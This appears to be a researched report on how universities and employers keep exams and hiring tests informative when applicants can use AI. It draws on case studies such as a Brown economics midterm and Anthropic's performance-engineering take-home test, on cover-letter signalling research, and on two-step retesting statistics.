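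That comparison helps rule out other explanations. Chirikov acknowledged in Axios' *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* (2026) that lecturers have reasons to mark leniently, since student evaluations can affect their promotion. But if lecturers everywhere had become more lenient, or students had learned more, grades should have risen about as much in the exam-based courses. The study can't separate forbidden AI help from permitted help, but the A is equally uninformative to someone reading the transcript either way.

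### A take-home midterm at Brown

In spring 2026 Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, gave the same class an unsupervised exam and then a supervised one. He normally examined the course, an advanced one on welfare economics and social choice, in person. But in December 2025 a gunman had killed two people at the university and wounded nine, two of them Serrano's students, and some students were still too traumatised to enter a classroom. Serrano therefore let the class take the midterm at home, according to *'Humanity has chosen to become idiots'* (Gioino, 2026). Students were not supposed to consult books or notes, but nobody was there to check.

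Serrano had made the exam harder than usual because students had unlimited time, yet 40 of the 86 students got a perfect score and the average was 96. When the teaching team put the questions to ChatGPT, it gave a convoluted argument for a result that has a short, direct proof, and many students had given the same argument.

Serrano then moved the final into a classroom and offered the class a chance to prove him wrong. If the scores were distributed roughly as on the midterm, both exams would count. Otherwise he would void the midterm. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine more didn't turn up for the final. Of these 27, 22 had perfect midterm scores. Svrluga (2026) reported in the Washington Post article *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* that the remaining 59 students averaged 48.6 and that nineteen failed.

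| | Midterm | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | At home, no supervision | In person, supervised |
| Time allowed | Unlimited | Three hours |
| Students who took it | 86 | 59 |
| Average score | 96 | 48.6 |
| Average in earlier years | 65–80 | Never below 65 |

The fall from 96 to 48.6 does not measure the AI's contribution alone, because the time limit and the questions also changed. An honest student could easily do worse in three hours in a room than in several days at home. The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’* attributes the whole fall to AI when it concludes that half of the apparent knowledge disappears without it.

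The earlier finals, also held in person, are a better comparison, and Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026) notes that none of them had averaged below 65. But the class had changed. The course had never had more than 30 students before, according to an El País report quoted in Pharyngula's *No! You're saying students cheat?* (2026), and the 2026 syllabus had promised that both exams would be take-home. That promise probably attracted weaker students. If 25 of the 59 students who sat the final were the kind who used to take the course, and they averaged 70, the other 34 would have averaged about 33. So the average could have fallen to a record low even if the usual students did as well as ever.

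The pattern of who left is much harder to explain without cheating. Of the 40 students with perfect midterms, 22 (55%) left or missed the final, compared with only five of the other 46 (11%). Some students may have stayed away because they were still afraid of sitting in a classroom, but there is no obvious reason for that fear to be five times as common among those who had scored 100. Students who had honestly earned a perfect score on a harder exam than usual also had the least reason to worry about another one.

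Some of the cheating may not have involved AI. Serrano told The Brown Daily Herald (*After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path*, 2026) that students who often studied together had handed in identical exams, losing points on the same questions. The case is strong evidence that the take-home exam no longer measured what individual students knew, but we can't tell from it how many of them used a chatbot.

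Students may also have arrived at the final knowing less than earlier classes did, if they had been using AI for their homework all term. Another economist at Brown, Sylvia Kuo, has seen exam scores fall over the past year in a course whose exams have stayed roughly the same for a decade. The Decoder also describes a study of more than 26,000 school students in central China. Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their exam scores had fallen by 20%.

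Serrano voided the midterm and gave the final 80% of the weight, which let him grade everyone without having to prove who had cheated. Detection could not have done this. The university's administrators had told him to report each suspected case separately, which he called "ridiculous", and dozens of hearings would have had to decide who copied what from whom. The second exam also helped the honest students. Sag, in *AI, Accommodations, and Assessment Integrity*, points to one student who did about equally well on both exams, and whose midterm score would have been the worst in the class.

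### Supervised exams

Serrano has given up take-home exams for good and will no longer count homework towards the final grade. Princeton's faculty voted in May 2026 to require supervision at all exams, ending a 133-year-old tradition of unsupervised exams under an honour code. Stanford has also begun to allow supervision.

Making a take-home exam harder protects it from AI only briefly at best. Sag, who teaches law at Emory University, traces how AI's scores on law exams have risen without human help. In January 2023, ChatGPT averaged a C+ on four real finals at the University of Minnesota. Later, law professors at Maryland gave eight of their exams to o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, and it got three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B. Those results came from simple prompts, but a determined student can also give the model the textbook and lecture notes.

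In a supervised exam, staff check each student's identity, control which devices and papers are in the room, and watch until everyone has handed in their work. This can keep AI out, but it limits what the exam can measure. Chirikov objects that exams cover only the skills that fit into a short, controlled session, while universities also teach students to work on a problem for weeks, revising as they go. An exam can test whether someone can prove a theorem in welfare economics, but not whether they can find a good research question, collect evidence for a month and abandon their first idea.

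Speed also affects the score. Sag cites a study in which law students' typing speeds ranged from 21 to 108 words a minute, a much wider spread than for handwriting. In the traditional American law exam, where students collect points for every issue they mention, fast typists have a large advantage. So do students with extra time, which universities grant as an adjustment for disability and which a third of the students in one of Sag's classes had. One student with double time told Sag that, without a word limit, he would have written 6,000 words and dumped his notes into the answer.

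Sag proposes a word limit far below what students could type. At 1,500 words in three hours, the slowest typist in that range needs 71 minutes for typing and the fastest 14, which leaves both well over an hour and a half to think. Extra time then still helps students who read or write slowly, but it helps everyone else less, so students have less reason to seek a diagnosis to improve their grades. Sag, who has dyslexia and ADHD, supports adjustments but thinks they should not decide a student's rank. The proposal seems sensible, although Sag has no before-and-after data for it. It also doesn't help students whose main difficulty is panic in an exam room, which was the reason for Brown's take-home midterm.

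Some adjustments can also leave students unsupervised. Students given a private room sometimes take the exam alone, and Sag has heard from students that others boasted of using AI there. This is hearsay, but a student could use AI in any room that nobody watches. A university can prevent this by paying for more invigilators.

Wearable devices are a more general threat. Glasses with a built-in camera and AI can show the wearer an answer, and Svrluga mentions ordinary-looking calculators that do something similar. Ofqual, which regulates school exams in England, wrote to exam boards about this in November 2026. Its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) calls for invigilators to be trained by summer 2027 to spot such devices, and warns that exam boards "cannot rely on invigilators alone".

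Exam halls therefore still involve some policing, but invigilators look for devices rather than traces of AI in the prose. A pair of camera glasses is much better evidence than a detector's score, and staff can remove the glasses before they affect the result. Devices will get harder to find as they get smaller, though.

### Questioning students about their work

An oral exam on submitted work adds a supervised conversation to a long assignment. The student might write a research report over several weeks, with whatever tools they like. An examiner reads it and picks out a few choices the student made, such as leaving out some of the data. The examiner asks the student to explain those choices, then asks what would happen to the conclusion if, for example, one of the assumptions were false. Someone who had memorised an AI's explanation of the report could answer the questions about the choices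 but would struggle with the hypothetical ones.

The university also has to decide how the conversation affects the mark. If the examiner uses it only to confirm authorship, a student can pass the conversation by knowing roughly what the report says, and an excellent analysis written by a chatbot still earns an excellent mark. If the examiner marks the understanding the student shows in the conversation, the report becomes mainly preparation, and who wrote it matters much less.

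Oral exams take a lot of staff time. With 200 students and 20 minutes each, including the time to agree on a mark, one examiner needs about 67 hours, and a second examiner doubles the staff time. Questioning students about a random sample of essays takes less time. If each essay has a 20% chance of being selected, a student who writes eight essays has an 83% chance of being questioned at least once. This may deter cheating, but it gives no direct evidence about the essays that aren't selected, so the university would have to rely on deterrence for those.

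Marks can also depend on luck. One examiner may be stricter than another, some questions are easier, and a student examined on Friday may have heard Monday's questions from a friend. Examiners can reduce this by starting with questions of equal difficulty from a large bank, marking against a written scheme, and recording the conversations so that a colleague can mark some of them again. Comparing the two sets of marks shows how far the result depends on the examiner. Measuring how far it depends on the questions requires examining some students twice, with different questions each time.

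A conversation with a professor also rewards confidence. A student who stammers or is anxious may understand the report perfectly but explain it badly. Sending the opening questions in advance or allowing pauses may help, and a student who can't manage the conversation could answer the same questions in writing under supervision.

AI interviewers could remove most of the staff time, and teachers at New York University tried one around the start of 2026. A voice system can ask each student about their own project and follow up on the answers, and another model can mark the transcript. But students still need supervision, because at home a second AI could listen to the questions and suggest answers. Saving staff time is also no use if the marks are unreliable. A fair trial would have human examiners mark the same recordings without seeing the AI's marks, and would have some students sit the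 exam twice. It would also measure how students with unusual accents or speech impairments fared, since mishearing them would add a new source of error.

Teachers can instead observe some stages of the work. Students might draft a plan in class, leave a copy with the teacher, continue at home, and return to write one section by hand or to revise a draft in response to a new source. Students can still consult AI between sessions and memorise what it wrote, so the observed stage has to require something they couldn't have prepared, such as a response to a new source. This takes less staff time than individual conversations because one teacher can watch a whole class, but it uses teaching time.

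### Two lanes

A university also has to decide which assessments to secure. The University of Bath and the University of Sydney use a two-lane model. In the secure lane, students work in a closed environment without AI. In the open lane, the designer assumes students will use AI. The model has no lane for unsupervised work with limited AI use, which the traffic-light schemes marked amber.

The two-lane approach has no middle lane for limited AI use because nobody can enforce the limits. Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* that allowing any AI use in a task usually means, in practice, allowing it for the whole task. A student who may use a chatbot to check grammar can also use it for everything else. With only two lanes, teachers no longer have to decide which uses of AI to allow within a task, but they face the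 difficult problem of deciding what an open assessment can still measure when every student has the AI's answer.

How the lanes combine into a grade matters just as much. Suppose open assignments count for 60%, a supervised exam counts for 40%, and the pass mark is 50. If an AI gets 85 on the assignments, a student who hands in its work already has 51 points and passes even with a zero in the exam. The university has then certified someone who showed no knowledge, even if the exam was secure.

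One solution is a hurdle, where students must pass the secure part to pass the course. A computer science course at Brown University goes further. Students must pass all three in-person exams, and their course grade can be at most one letter better than the lower of their grades on the second and third exams. Someone with perfect assignments and a C on the third exam therefore gets at most a B. This limit doesn't apply to the first exam, so a student who starts badly can still get an A.

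Hurdles make each secure assessment more important, which also makes its errors more harmful. A student who has a migraine on exam day could fail the whole course despite months of good work. Students therefore need a second attempt with different questions, and the university has to write and supervise that exam too.

### A few checkpoints across a degree

Running a separate secure exam for every course quickly becomes expensive. Lodge and colleagues wrote their guidance for TEQSA, Australia's higher education regulator. Australian providers must be able to show that graduates achieved what their degrees promise. Lodge and colleagues consider it "all but impossible" to detect AI use with certainty, and recommend redesigning assessments instead of investing mainly in detection. Their guidance isn't binding. It isn't independent support for Corbin and colleagues' view of structural change,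 because it cites their paper and shares an author with it.

The guidance describes three routes that Australian universities have taken. A unit is a single course within a degree.

| Route | Where the secure assessments are | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole degree | At several points across the degree | Fewer are needed | Departments must coordinate |
| Every unit | At least one in each unit, as a hurdle | Quick to introduce | Dozens of assessments to keep secure |
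| Mixed | Shared in some groups of units, separate in others | Possible in stages | Hard to explain; some outcomes may go untested |

Lodge and colleagues consider the whole-degree route the most comprehensive response, but they say it works best for degrees with a fixed sequence of courses, such as professional ones. In medicine, where the approach began, all students have to master much the same material. A student who combines philosophy with statistics and some Japanese may never reach a checkpoint that tests all three. The approach has few successful examples in flexible degrees, so the second or third route may be the only practical one for now.

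Holding secure assessments at a few checkpoints instead of in every unit could save a lot of staff time. In a hypothetical degree with 24 units and 200 students, 20-minute oral exams with one examiner would take 1,600 staff hours per cohort if held in every unit, but 400 if held at six checkpoints. The university could use some of the hours saved for a second examiner or for retakes.

A standard formula in test theory, the Spearman–Brown formula, shows why a single checkpoint is not enough. The reliability *r* of a test is the correlation between people's scores on two equivalent versions of it, so 1 means that luck plays no part. If several such tests are combined, the reliability of the average is:

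*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of tests. If a short oral exam has a reliability of 0.5, then four of them together have a reliability of 0.80, and six have 0.86. Most of the improvement comes from the first few, which supports the idea that a degree needs several secure checkpoints but not dozens. The formula assumes that all the tests measure the same ability and that their errors are independent. Neither is quite true over three years of study, and a student who freezes in one oral exam will probably freeze in the next, so combining different formats is safer than repeating one.

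The checkpoints also have to be linked to the rest of the degree. If they come only at the end of each year, a student can let an AI do the coursework for months before anyone notices that they have learned nothing. Lodge and colleagues warn that students may become confused if teaching and assessment become disconnected. A short supervised task early in the year, which doesn't count towards the degree, could reveal the problem to both the student and the teacher while there is still time to fix it.

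### Should universities return to the exam hall?

The Office for Students, which regulates English universities, took a similar position in November 2026. Its *Making AI work for students* (2026), written with the charity Advance HE, says that students can often use AI to do well in unsupervised assessments without having the knowledge being tested. It concludes that assessments designed to prevent AI use "will often be the most effective". The regulator also counts presentations and practical tests as secure, and accepts assessments that include AI if universities design them carefully.

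The report draws on conversations with more than 300 students and staff. These are good evidence of how confused the current rules are and what students worry about, but they can't show that graduates know more if their university sets more exams. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, finds the conclusions unarguable but fairly obvious, and says that universities, many short of money, need guidance on carrying out the changes more than advice on which to make.

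The criticism that got the most attention came from Kelly Coate, the provost of Richmond American University London. Coate called a return to in-person exams the "worst thing" universities could do, according to Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026). Turner's *Kelly Coate rejects Ofqual return to in-person exams* (2026), whose headline names the wrong regulator, gives a fuller quotation with a narrower objection, to exams "as a whole-institution approach". Coate was also disappointed that the report had mentioned exams as a possibly secure method at all.

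The Office for Students didn't propose exams for everything or order universities to use any particular method. Coate is right that an all-exam degree would be a poor test of many skills, for the reasons Chirikov gives. Universities also had good reasons to move away from exams before ChatGPT. Woon (2025), in *Rethinking Exams in the Age of AI*, mentions concerns about fairness and the criticism that exams often measure how good people are at taking exams. But none of this makes an unsupervised essay informative again. Josh Freeman, the regulator's strategy manager, pointed out in reply that take-home essays also have a fairness problem, because some students can pay for better AI.

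Universities can keep coursework even if it counts for little of the grade. *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* (Rust, 2026) argues that protecting the integrity of assessment doesn't require scrapping coursework. "Formative" work is what students do to learn and get feedback, as opposed to work that certifies what they know. A student who has an AI write a practice essay mostly harms themselves, so the teacher doesn't need to police it.

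Students may not bother with work that doesn't count, though. The university teacher who writes the blog Pharyngula therefore keeps weekly online quizzes, worth less than 10% of the grade, and tells students to "cheat freely" and work through them together. But if quizzes are worth 10%, a student who averages 45 on everything else and gets full marks on the quizzes by copying ends up with 50.5. That student passes where the pass mark is 50, so a course like this still needs a hurdle.

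The timing of the change also matters. *From coursework to exam halls*, McConochie's article in the student newspaper Epigram, complains that English students who had spent years learning to write coursework suddenly faced exams in their final year. Many hadn't sat in an exam hall since school. Their first results would partly measure how quickly they adapted to the format, which is another threat to validity. A university can avoid most of this by starting with new students and giving them practice exams that don't count, but it will keep awarding some degrees on the basis of the old essays until its existing students graduate.

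## Can a hiring test be built that AI cannot take for the candidate?

Employers often start by giving applicants a test to take at home, because they can't interview everyone. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept such a test useful for about two years while letting applicants use AI, but it had to redesign the test whenever a new Claude model matched the applicants' performance. Other employers have gone back to watching applicants work.

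### A take-home test for performance engineers

Performance engineers make programs run faster on particular hardware. In November 2023 Anthropic had too few of them, so Tristan Hume, now a lead on its performance engineering team, asked on Twitter for interested people to get in touch. More promising people replied than the company could interview, so he spent two weeks writing a test to sort them. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, which Hume published in January 2026, describes what had happened to the test since.

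Candidates receive a program that simulates an imaginary chip, similar to the ones AI companies use to train models, and some slow code that runs on it. The code sends many inputs down a branching tree. Candidates must rewrite it to finish in as few clock cycles (the chip's basic time steps) as possible. The chip can carry out several instructions in the same cycle, apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and divide work among several cores. The starting code does one thing at a time, so candidates speed it up by rearranging the work to use more of the chip at once.

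Hume wanted the test to resemble the job. Candidates worked for four hours in their own editor with nobody watching, which gave them time to understand an unfamiliar system and build tools for finding errors. The first version contained a bug that they had to fix before starting. He avoided problems that depend on a single insight, because luck then matters too much, and he made the task deep enough that even strong candidates wouldn't finish. The test required no knowledge of machine learning, since most performance engineers at the time hadn't worked in that field.

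Anthropic normally asks candidates not to use AI in take-home tests, but it explicitly allowed AI in this one. Engineers use AI at work, and Hume expected a long problem to be too hard for AI to solve completely, so candidates would still have to show their own skill.

About 1,000 candidates completed the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineering team. The highest scorer among those who had answered the Twitter post soon found a way around a software bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, and Anthropic might have overlooked them if it had only read their CVs. This is good evidence that high scorers tended to do well in the job, though nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have performed.

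### How Claude caught up

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4, which on its own beat almost every human result within the four-hour limit, though the test could still pick out the very strongest candidates.

The original problem was much deeper than anyone could explore in four hours, so Hume looked for the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started version 2 there. He added new features to the chip and removed the part about multiple cores, which Claude had already solved. He also cut the time limit to two hours, because candidates had trouble finding four free hours, which delayed hiring by weeks. Version 2 relied more on clever ideas and less on debugging or writing a lot of code.

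It lasted several months. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 reached Anthropic's pass mark in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded that the chip couldn't move data to and from memory any faster. Most people reach the same conclusion, but there are tricks that get around the limit. Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, and it found the trick. After two hours, it had matched the best human score for that time limit, set by a candidate who had used Claude 4 heavily. Hume's hint made the comparison unfair, but a more rigorous run on Anthropic's internal testing software confirmed that the model could beat people in two hours.

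Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. He knew that a ban would be hard to enforce on people working at home. Even if it could be enforced, he thought a test should be able to show what engineers add when they work with AI, because engineers at Anthropic still contribute a lot that way.

Others proposed allowing AI but requiring candidates to do substantially better than Claude alone. Hume rejected this because of the two-hour limit. People typically spend half that time understanding the problem, while Claude starts improving the code much sooner. A candidate trying to direct Claude would always be trying to understand changes it had already made, so the best strategy might be to watch without intervening. People can still improve on Claude's work when they have more time, but few applicants would accept a test that takes a week.

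### Realistic problems or unfamiliar ones

For his first attempt at a replacement, Hume used one of the harder problems he had solved at Anthropic. It involved transposing data (turning the rows of a table into columns) without causing bank conflicts, which are delays when several requests need the same part of a chip's memory at once. Claude helped him build the new test in less than a day. Opus 4.5 then rearranged the whole computation so that the data didn't need transposing, a solution Hume hadn't thought of.

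Hume changed the problem to rule this out, and Claude then found the best solution only when he gave it more time to think. Engineers on many kinds of hardware have struggled with the same problem, so Claude had probably seen plenty of relevant material in training. A quick trial can therefore understate the AI-alone score. If Hume had relied on one, he would have thought the test was safe, even though a candidate could have solved it by using a slower setting.

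For his second attempt, Hume wrote deliberately strange puzzles in the style of Zachtronics games, which set programming problems on imaginary machines that allow very few instructions. In one of these games, each chip holds only about ten instructions and can store one or two numbers, so players have to keep track of information in unusual ways, such as by which line of the program is running. Hume scored solutions by how few instructions they used. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried, so he wrote more and had colleagues check that people less familiar with the puzzles than he was could still beat the model.

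The puzzles come without tools for seeing what a program is doing. Candidates can add a few lines that print intermediate results or ask an AI to build a proper debugging tool, and part of the test is judging which is worth the time. They can still use AI, but it doesn't solve the main problem for them.

Hume regrets giving up the realism of his original test. He says the original worked because it "resembled real work", while the replacement works because it "simulates novel work". These goals conflict because engineers have written most about ordinary engineering problems, so a model will have learned a lot about them. A problem that nobody has met before avoids this, but it is less like the job, so an employer has more reason to doubt that people who solve it will be good at the job.

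The early evidence is encouraging but limited. Hume reports that puzzle scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, and that one of his most capable colleagues scored higher than any candidate so far. He gives no figures, and the candidates hadn't been at Anthropic long enough to show whether the puzzles predict performance there as well as the old test did.

### Has the puzzle test survived newer models?

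Anthropic published the original take-home as an open challenge, so anyone can run new models on it. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* describes a public leaderboard, unaffiliated with Anthropic, that includes results for two later Claude models. The table combines these results with Hume's figures. Fewer cycles is better, and the best human result within two hours was about 1,790 cycles.

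| Model | Conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours, Anthropic's testing software | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Informal session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours, Anthropic's testing software | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than 2 hours | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours, Anthropic's testing software | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours, improved testing software | 1,363 |
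| Claude Opus 4.8 | One attempt, 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Fable 5 | One attempt, 4 hours | 999 |

In January 2026, the fastest human solution, written with no time limit, was still much faster than Claude's best. Fable 5 has since written a solution that takes 44% fewer cycles than the best one a human wrote in two hours. Each leaderboard figure comes from a single run, and the newer models may have seen solutions in training because the test was already public. Even so, an employer still using the old test with AI allowed would mostly learn which candidates had the newest model.

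None of these results come from the puzzle test, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how later models do on it. Hume tested it on Opus 4.5 and wrote that he was curious how long it would last. One earlier version failed within about a year and a half and the next within several months, so it would be unwise to assume the puzzles still work.

Anthropic can also try a test on its own models before anyone else can use them, which most employers cannot do. Another company would have to run its test on every important new model on the day of release, and some of that week's applicants might still use the model on the test first.

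### What AI did to the cover letter

Applicants show a skill in a take-home test, whereas an employer can learn something from a cover letter just because it takes effort to write. The economist Michael Spence explained how this works in 1973. If an action that takes effort is easier for able people than for others, able people are more likely to find it worthwhile, so an employer can treat it as a sign of ability even if it isn't useful in itself. But if AI makes the action almost effortless for everyone, it stops being informative.

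Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this in *Making Talk Cheap*, using data from Freelancer.com, where employers advertise small one-off jobs and workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. Slightly more than half of the jobs were posted before ChatGPT's release.

To measure how well a proposal fitted the job, they had a language model give it 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine questions. Five asked about customisation, such as whether the worker had clearly read the details of the advertisement. The other four asked about general qualities, such as clear English and relevant experience. If *C* is the total for the first five questions and *G* the total for the other four, the score is:

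*s* = (18/28) × (2*C* + *G*)

The score runs from 0 to 18. A proposal got a *C* of zero if it was nearly identical to another by the same worker, since copying takes no effort. On a small sample, the model's ratings were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' ratings were to each other.

Before ChatGPT, employers cared about these proposals. A score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers spent less than a minute and a half on an average application, but those who spent longer got higher scores and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

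In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 before ChatGPT, and those that workers spent longer on scored lower. By spring 2024 the higher score was worth only $15 to employers, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well. The average number of applications per job had also risen from 29 to 63.

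Galdin and Silbert then estimated how this could affect who gets hired. They built a mathematical model of the market before ChatGPT, in which able workers find it easier to write a good proposal, and recalculated the outcome without proposals. In this simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The information employers still have, such as a worker's reputation on the site, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability. Price therefore matters more in hiring, which puts able workers at a disadvantage because they tend to charge more.

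The able workers bear most of the loss. Average wages fall by 5% in the simulation, but employers are slightly better off, because the lower prices they pay more than make up for hiring weaker workers. The total benefit to both sides falls by only 1%.

These percentages describe a simulated market in which proposals are worthless, while real employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. Workers' ability is also an estimate based on their bids and effort, because nobody tested it. The drop in what employers would pay for a good proposal is much more direct evidence.

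Employers can also look for other information, and on this website they did. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed 5.8 million applications from 2023, using a simpler measure of how closely a letter's wording matched the advertisement. After the writing tool appeared, the correlation between this match and employer replies fell by 52%, while the correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores, which are based on past jobs, rose by 22%. Overall hiring and wages showed no sign of change, although the data end only five months after the launch.

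A work history is harder to fake than a letter, so relying on it was a sensible response. But this favours established people over talented newcomers, who have no history to show. Anthropic, by contrast, used its take-home test to find excellent engineers among new graduates. If employers give up on tests and letters because of AI, inexperienced applicants have the most to lose.

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) conclude in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can either increase or decrease the mistakes people make when they screen applicants. AI hides the differences between weak and strong applicants if it mainly helps the weak ones, but it could reveal differences if strong applicants are also better at using it. Cui and colleagues found some of both. The tool they studied improved the letters of poor writers most, but better writers spent more time editing its drafts, and more editing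 was associated with a higher chance of getting the job.

Employers may also know which parts of a letter to ignore. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved weaker applicants' letters without getting them more interviews. It attributes this to the improvements being in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

### Interviews in person and on screen

An interviewer in the same room can see whether a candidate is using a chatbot. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a podcast in June 2025 that the company would introduce "at least one round of in-person interviews" to check that candidates knew the fundamentals. According to Axios' *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots* (2025), Cisco and McKinsey have also brought back in-person interviews for part of their hiring. A recruitment firm in Dallas estimated that the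 share of in-person interview requests from its clients had risen from 5% to 30% in a year.

A live interview can use questions that AI answers easily, because this matters much less if the candidate has no access to a model during the interview. In 2023, Hume wrote a live interview question that was meant to resist AI. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet later solved the second. Anthropic still uses the question, since its other live questions don't resist AI either.

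Many large technology companies have been slow to change. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, quotes an engineer whose employer was "moving slowly" despite numerous cheating incidents. It suggests that bringing back in-person interviews may be easier than introducing rules against cheating. It also reports that a smaller company dismissed an engineer after two weeks, on learning that the engineer had used AI to cheat in a remote interview. Flying a few finalists to an office costs much less than a hire like that, but flying in every applicant is not feasible.

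An employer can also question candidates about code they wrote at home, as universities do with submitted reports, and ask them to adapt it to a changed requirement. This lets employers keep the task long and realistic, but questioning candidates over a video call works reliably only if somebody controls what they can see.

Without that control, interviewers have to guess. A Manchester recruiter in Tech Times UK's *It's Like an Autocue* (2026) looks for delays, filler phrases and unnatural language. Nervous people and people speaking a second language show the same signs. The article also cites a survey by Britain's Institute of Student Employers, in which 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct by applicants, including unauthorised AI use. That figure doesn't measure how common cheating is, because an employer with one suspicious applicant among thousands counts as much as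 one with hundreds.

Recruiters also make the opposite mistake of turning away real candidates because they take them for AI. *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026) reports that 90% of recruiters in another survey admitted doing this. This figure doesn't measure how many candidates they wrongly rejected either, but an applicant who loses a job this way may never find out why and has no equivalent of a university appeal.

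Some employers monitor remote tests through the candidate's camera or with software that blocks other programs. *Influence of Proctored Remote Versus Onsite Assessment on Candidate Scores* (Campion, Campion and Strah, 2025) compared 902 applicants whom staff watched through their computer cameras with 891 who came to the organisation's premises. Both groups took the same tests for the same kinds of jobs at about the same time. Their average scores did not differ on reasoning tests or written case exercises. Remote applicants did better in structured interviews, and their overall pass rate was 5% higher.

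If many of the remote applicants had cheated successfully, they should have scored higher on the reasoning tests. It is reassuring that they didn't, but distractions at home might have lowered some scores while cheating raised others. The study also wasn't designed to look for AI use, and a few people could have used a second device out of the camera's view without noticeably changing the averages. Monitoring may be good enough for an early round, where the main aim is to stop casual cheating, but it is weaker than testing applicants in person.

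### Testing candidates twice

Long before ChatGPT, employers who tested applicants online worried that a friend might help them or take the test for them. One solution was to let everyone take the test at home, then give those who passed a second, shorter test under supervision. The International Test Commission recommends this in its guidelines and advises employers to warn applicants in advance, since the warning may discourage cheating.

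People's scores vary from day to day, so the employer has to decide how large a drop is suspicious. A common method compares the drop with the uncertainty of both measurements:

*Z* = (*θ*₁ − *θ*₂) / √(*SE*₁² + *SE*₂²)

Here *θ*₁ is the ability estimated from the unsupervised test and *θ*₂ the ability estimated from the supervised one, on a scale where most people fall between −2 and 2. The standard errors, *SE*₁ and *SE*₂, measure how imprecise each estimate is. Only about 1% of honest people would, by chance, show a drop large enough to put *Z* above 2.32.

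Aguado, Vidal and colleagues (2018), in *Cheating on Unproctored Internet Test Applications*, tested the method on an English grammar test with 30 questions at home and 10 under supervision. For someone of average ability, the standard errors of the two scores were about 0.20 and 0.37, which gives a standard error of 0.42 for the difference between them. A candidate's score therefore has to fall by almost a whole point under supervision before the method flags it. That is roughly the difference between an average candidate and one in the top sixth.

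As a result, the short retest misses many people who cheated a little. In simulations, a slightly adjusted version of the method caught 54% to 60% of fairly able candidates who had gained one point by cheating, but only 13% to 19% of the weakest ones. It wrongly flagged at most 2.9% of honest candidates. A longer supervised test would do better but cost more. *Unproctored Internet test verification* (2011) found in simulations that a retest could be almost four times shorter without catching fewer cheats if its questions depended on the candidate's answers and it stopped once the result was clear.

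Aguado and colleagues then applied the method to real applicants at a Spanish company in 2012 and 2013. Of 954 people who had done well enough at home to take the supervised test, about 132 (13.84%) looked like cheats. When they took the home test, nobody had told them a supervised one would follow. The suspected cheats also took almost six seconds longer per supervised question than expected from their home scores, which is consistent with those scores being too high.

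The true number of cheats may have been lower. The company retested only people who had done well, and a group chosen for high scores always includes some who were lucky. Their scores tend to fall the second time even if they were honest, and the formula doesn't allow for this.

Other studies from before ChatGPT found less cheating. Kantrowitz and Dainis (2014, cited by Aguado and colleagues) flagged 6.4% of applicants at a threshold where chance alone would flag 5%. *Two-step testing in employee selection* (Nye, Do and colleagues) found no evidence of cheating among 856 applicants who took a perceptual speed test, which leaves little time to get help. *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2018) combined many such comparisons and found that people scored higher without supervision, but by less on tests whose answers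 are hard to look up online. Campion and colleagues give the average difference as 0.20 standard deviations, or 0.27 where the result mattered a lot to the test-taker.

These small averages can hide large individual gains. If a tenth of applicants cheat, an average difference of 0.20 standard deviations means that each cheater gained two standard deviations. That is enough to lift an average applicant into the top 3%, where employers look for people to hire.

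The old figures are also a poor guide to cheating today. In 2012, a candidate who wanted help needed an able friend or a fast search. A chatbot may now easily complete even a test whose answers were hard to look up. Campion and colleagues warn that AI may make any unsupervised test inadvisable for important decisions.

Retesting can still work, depending on how the employer uses the second score. In the Spanish procedure, applicants who weren't flagged kept their score from home, so a cheat who escaped detection kept the benefit. This makes the retest a form of detection, although unlike judging someone's prose, it measures the ability the employer cares about. If the employer instead bases the decision only on the supervised score, help with the first test can't raise anyone's final result, but the supervised test has to be long enough to be reliable by itself.

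A supervised second test doesn't help honest applicants who never reach it. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the 100 with the best results on the first test are invited to the second. If 150 applicants submit AI answers that beat everyone else's work, all 100 places go to people who used AI. The supervised test will rank those 100 correctly, but if people who use AI are no more able on average than the others, the employer could have found an equally good group by drawing 100 names at random, which would also have given the honest applicants a chance.

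## Why can forecasting tournaments tolerate AI help, and where does that fail?

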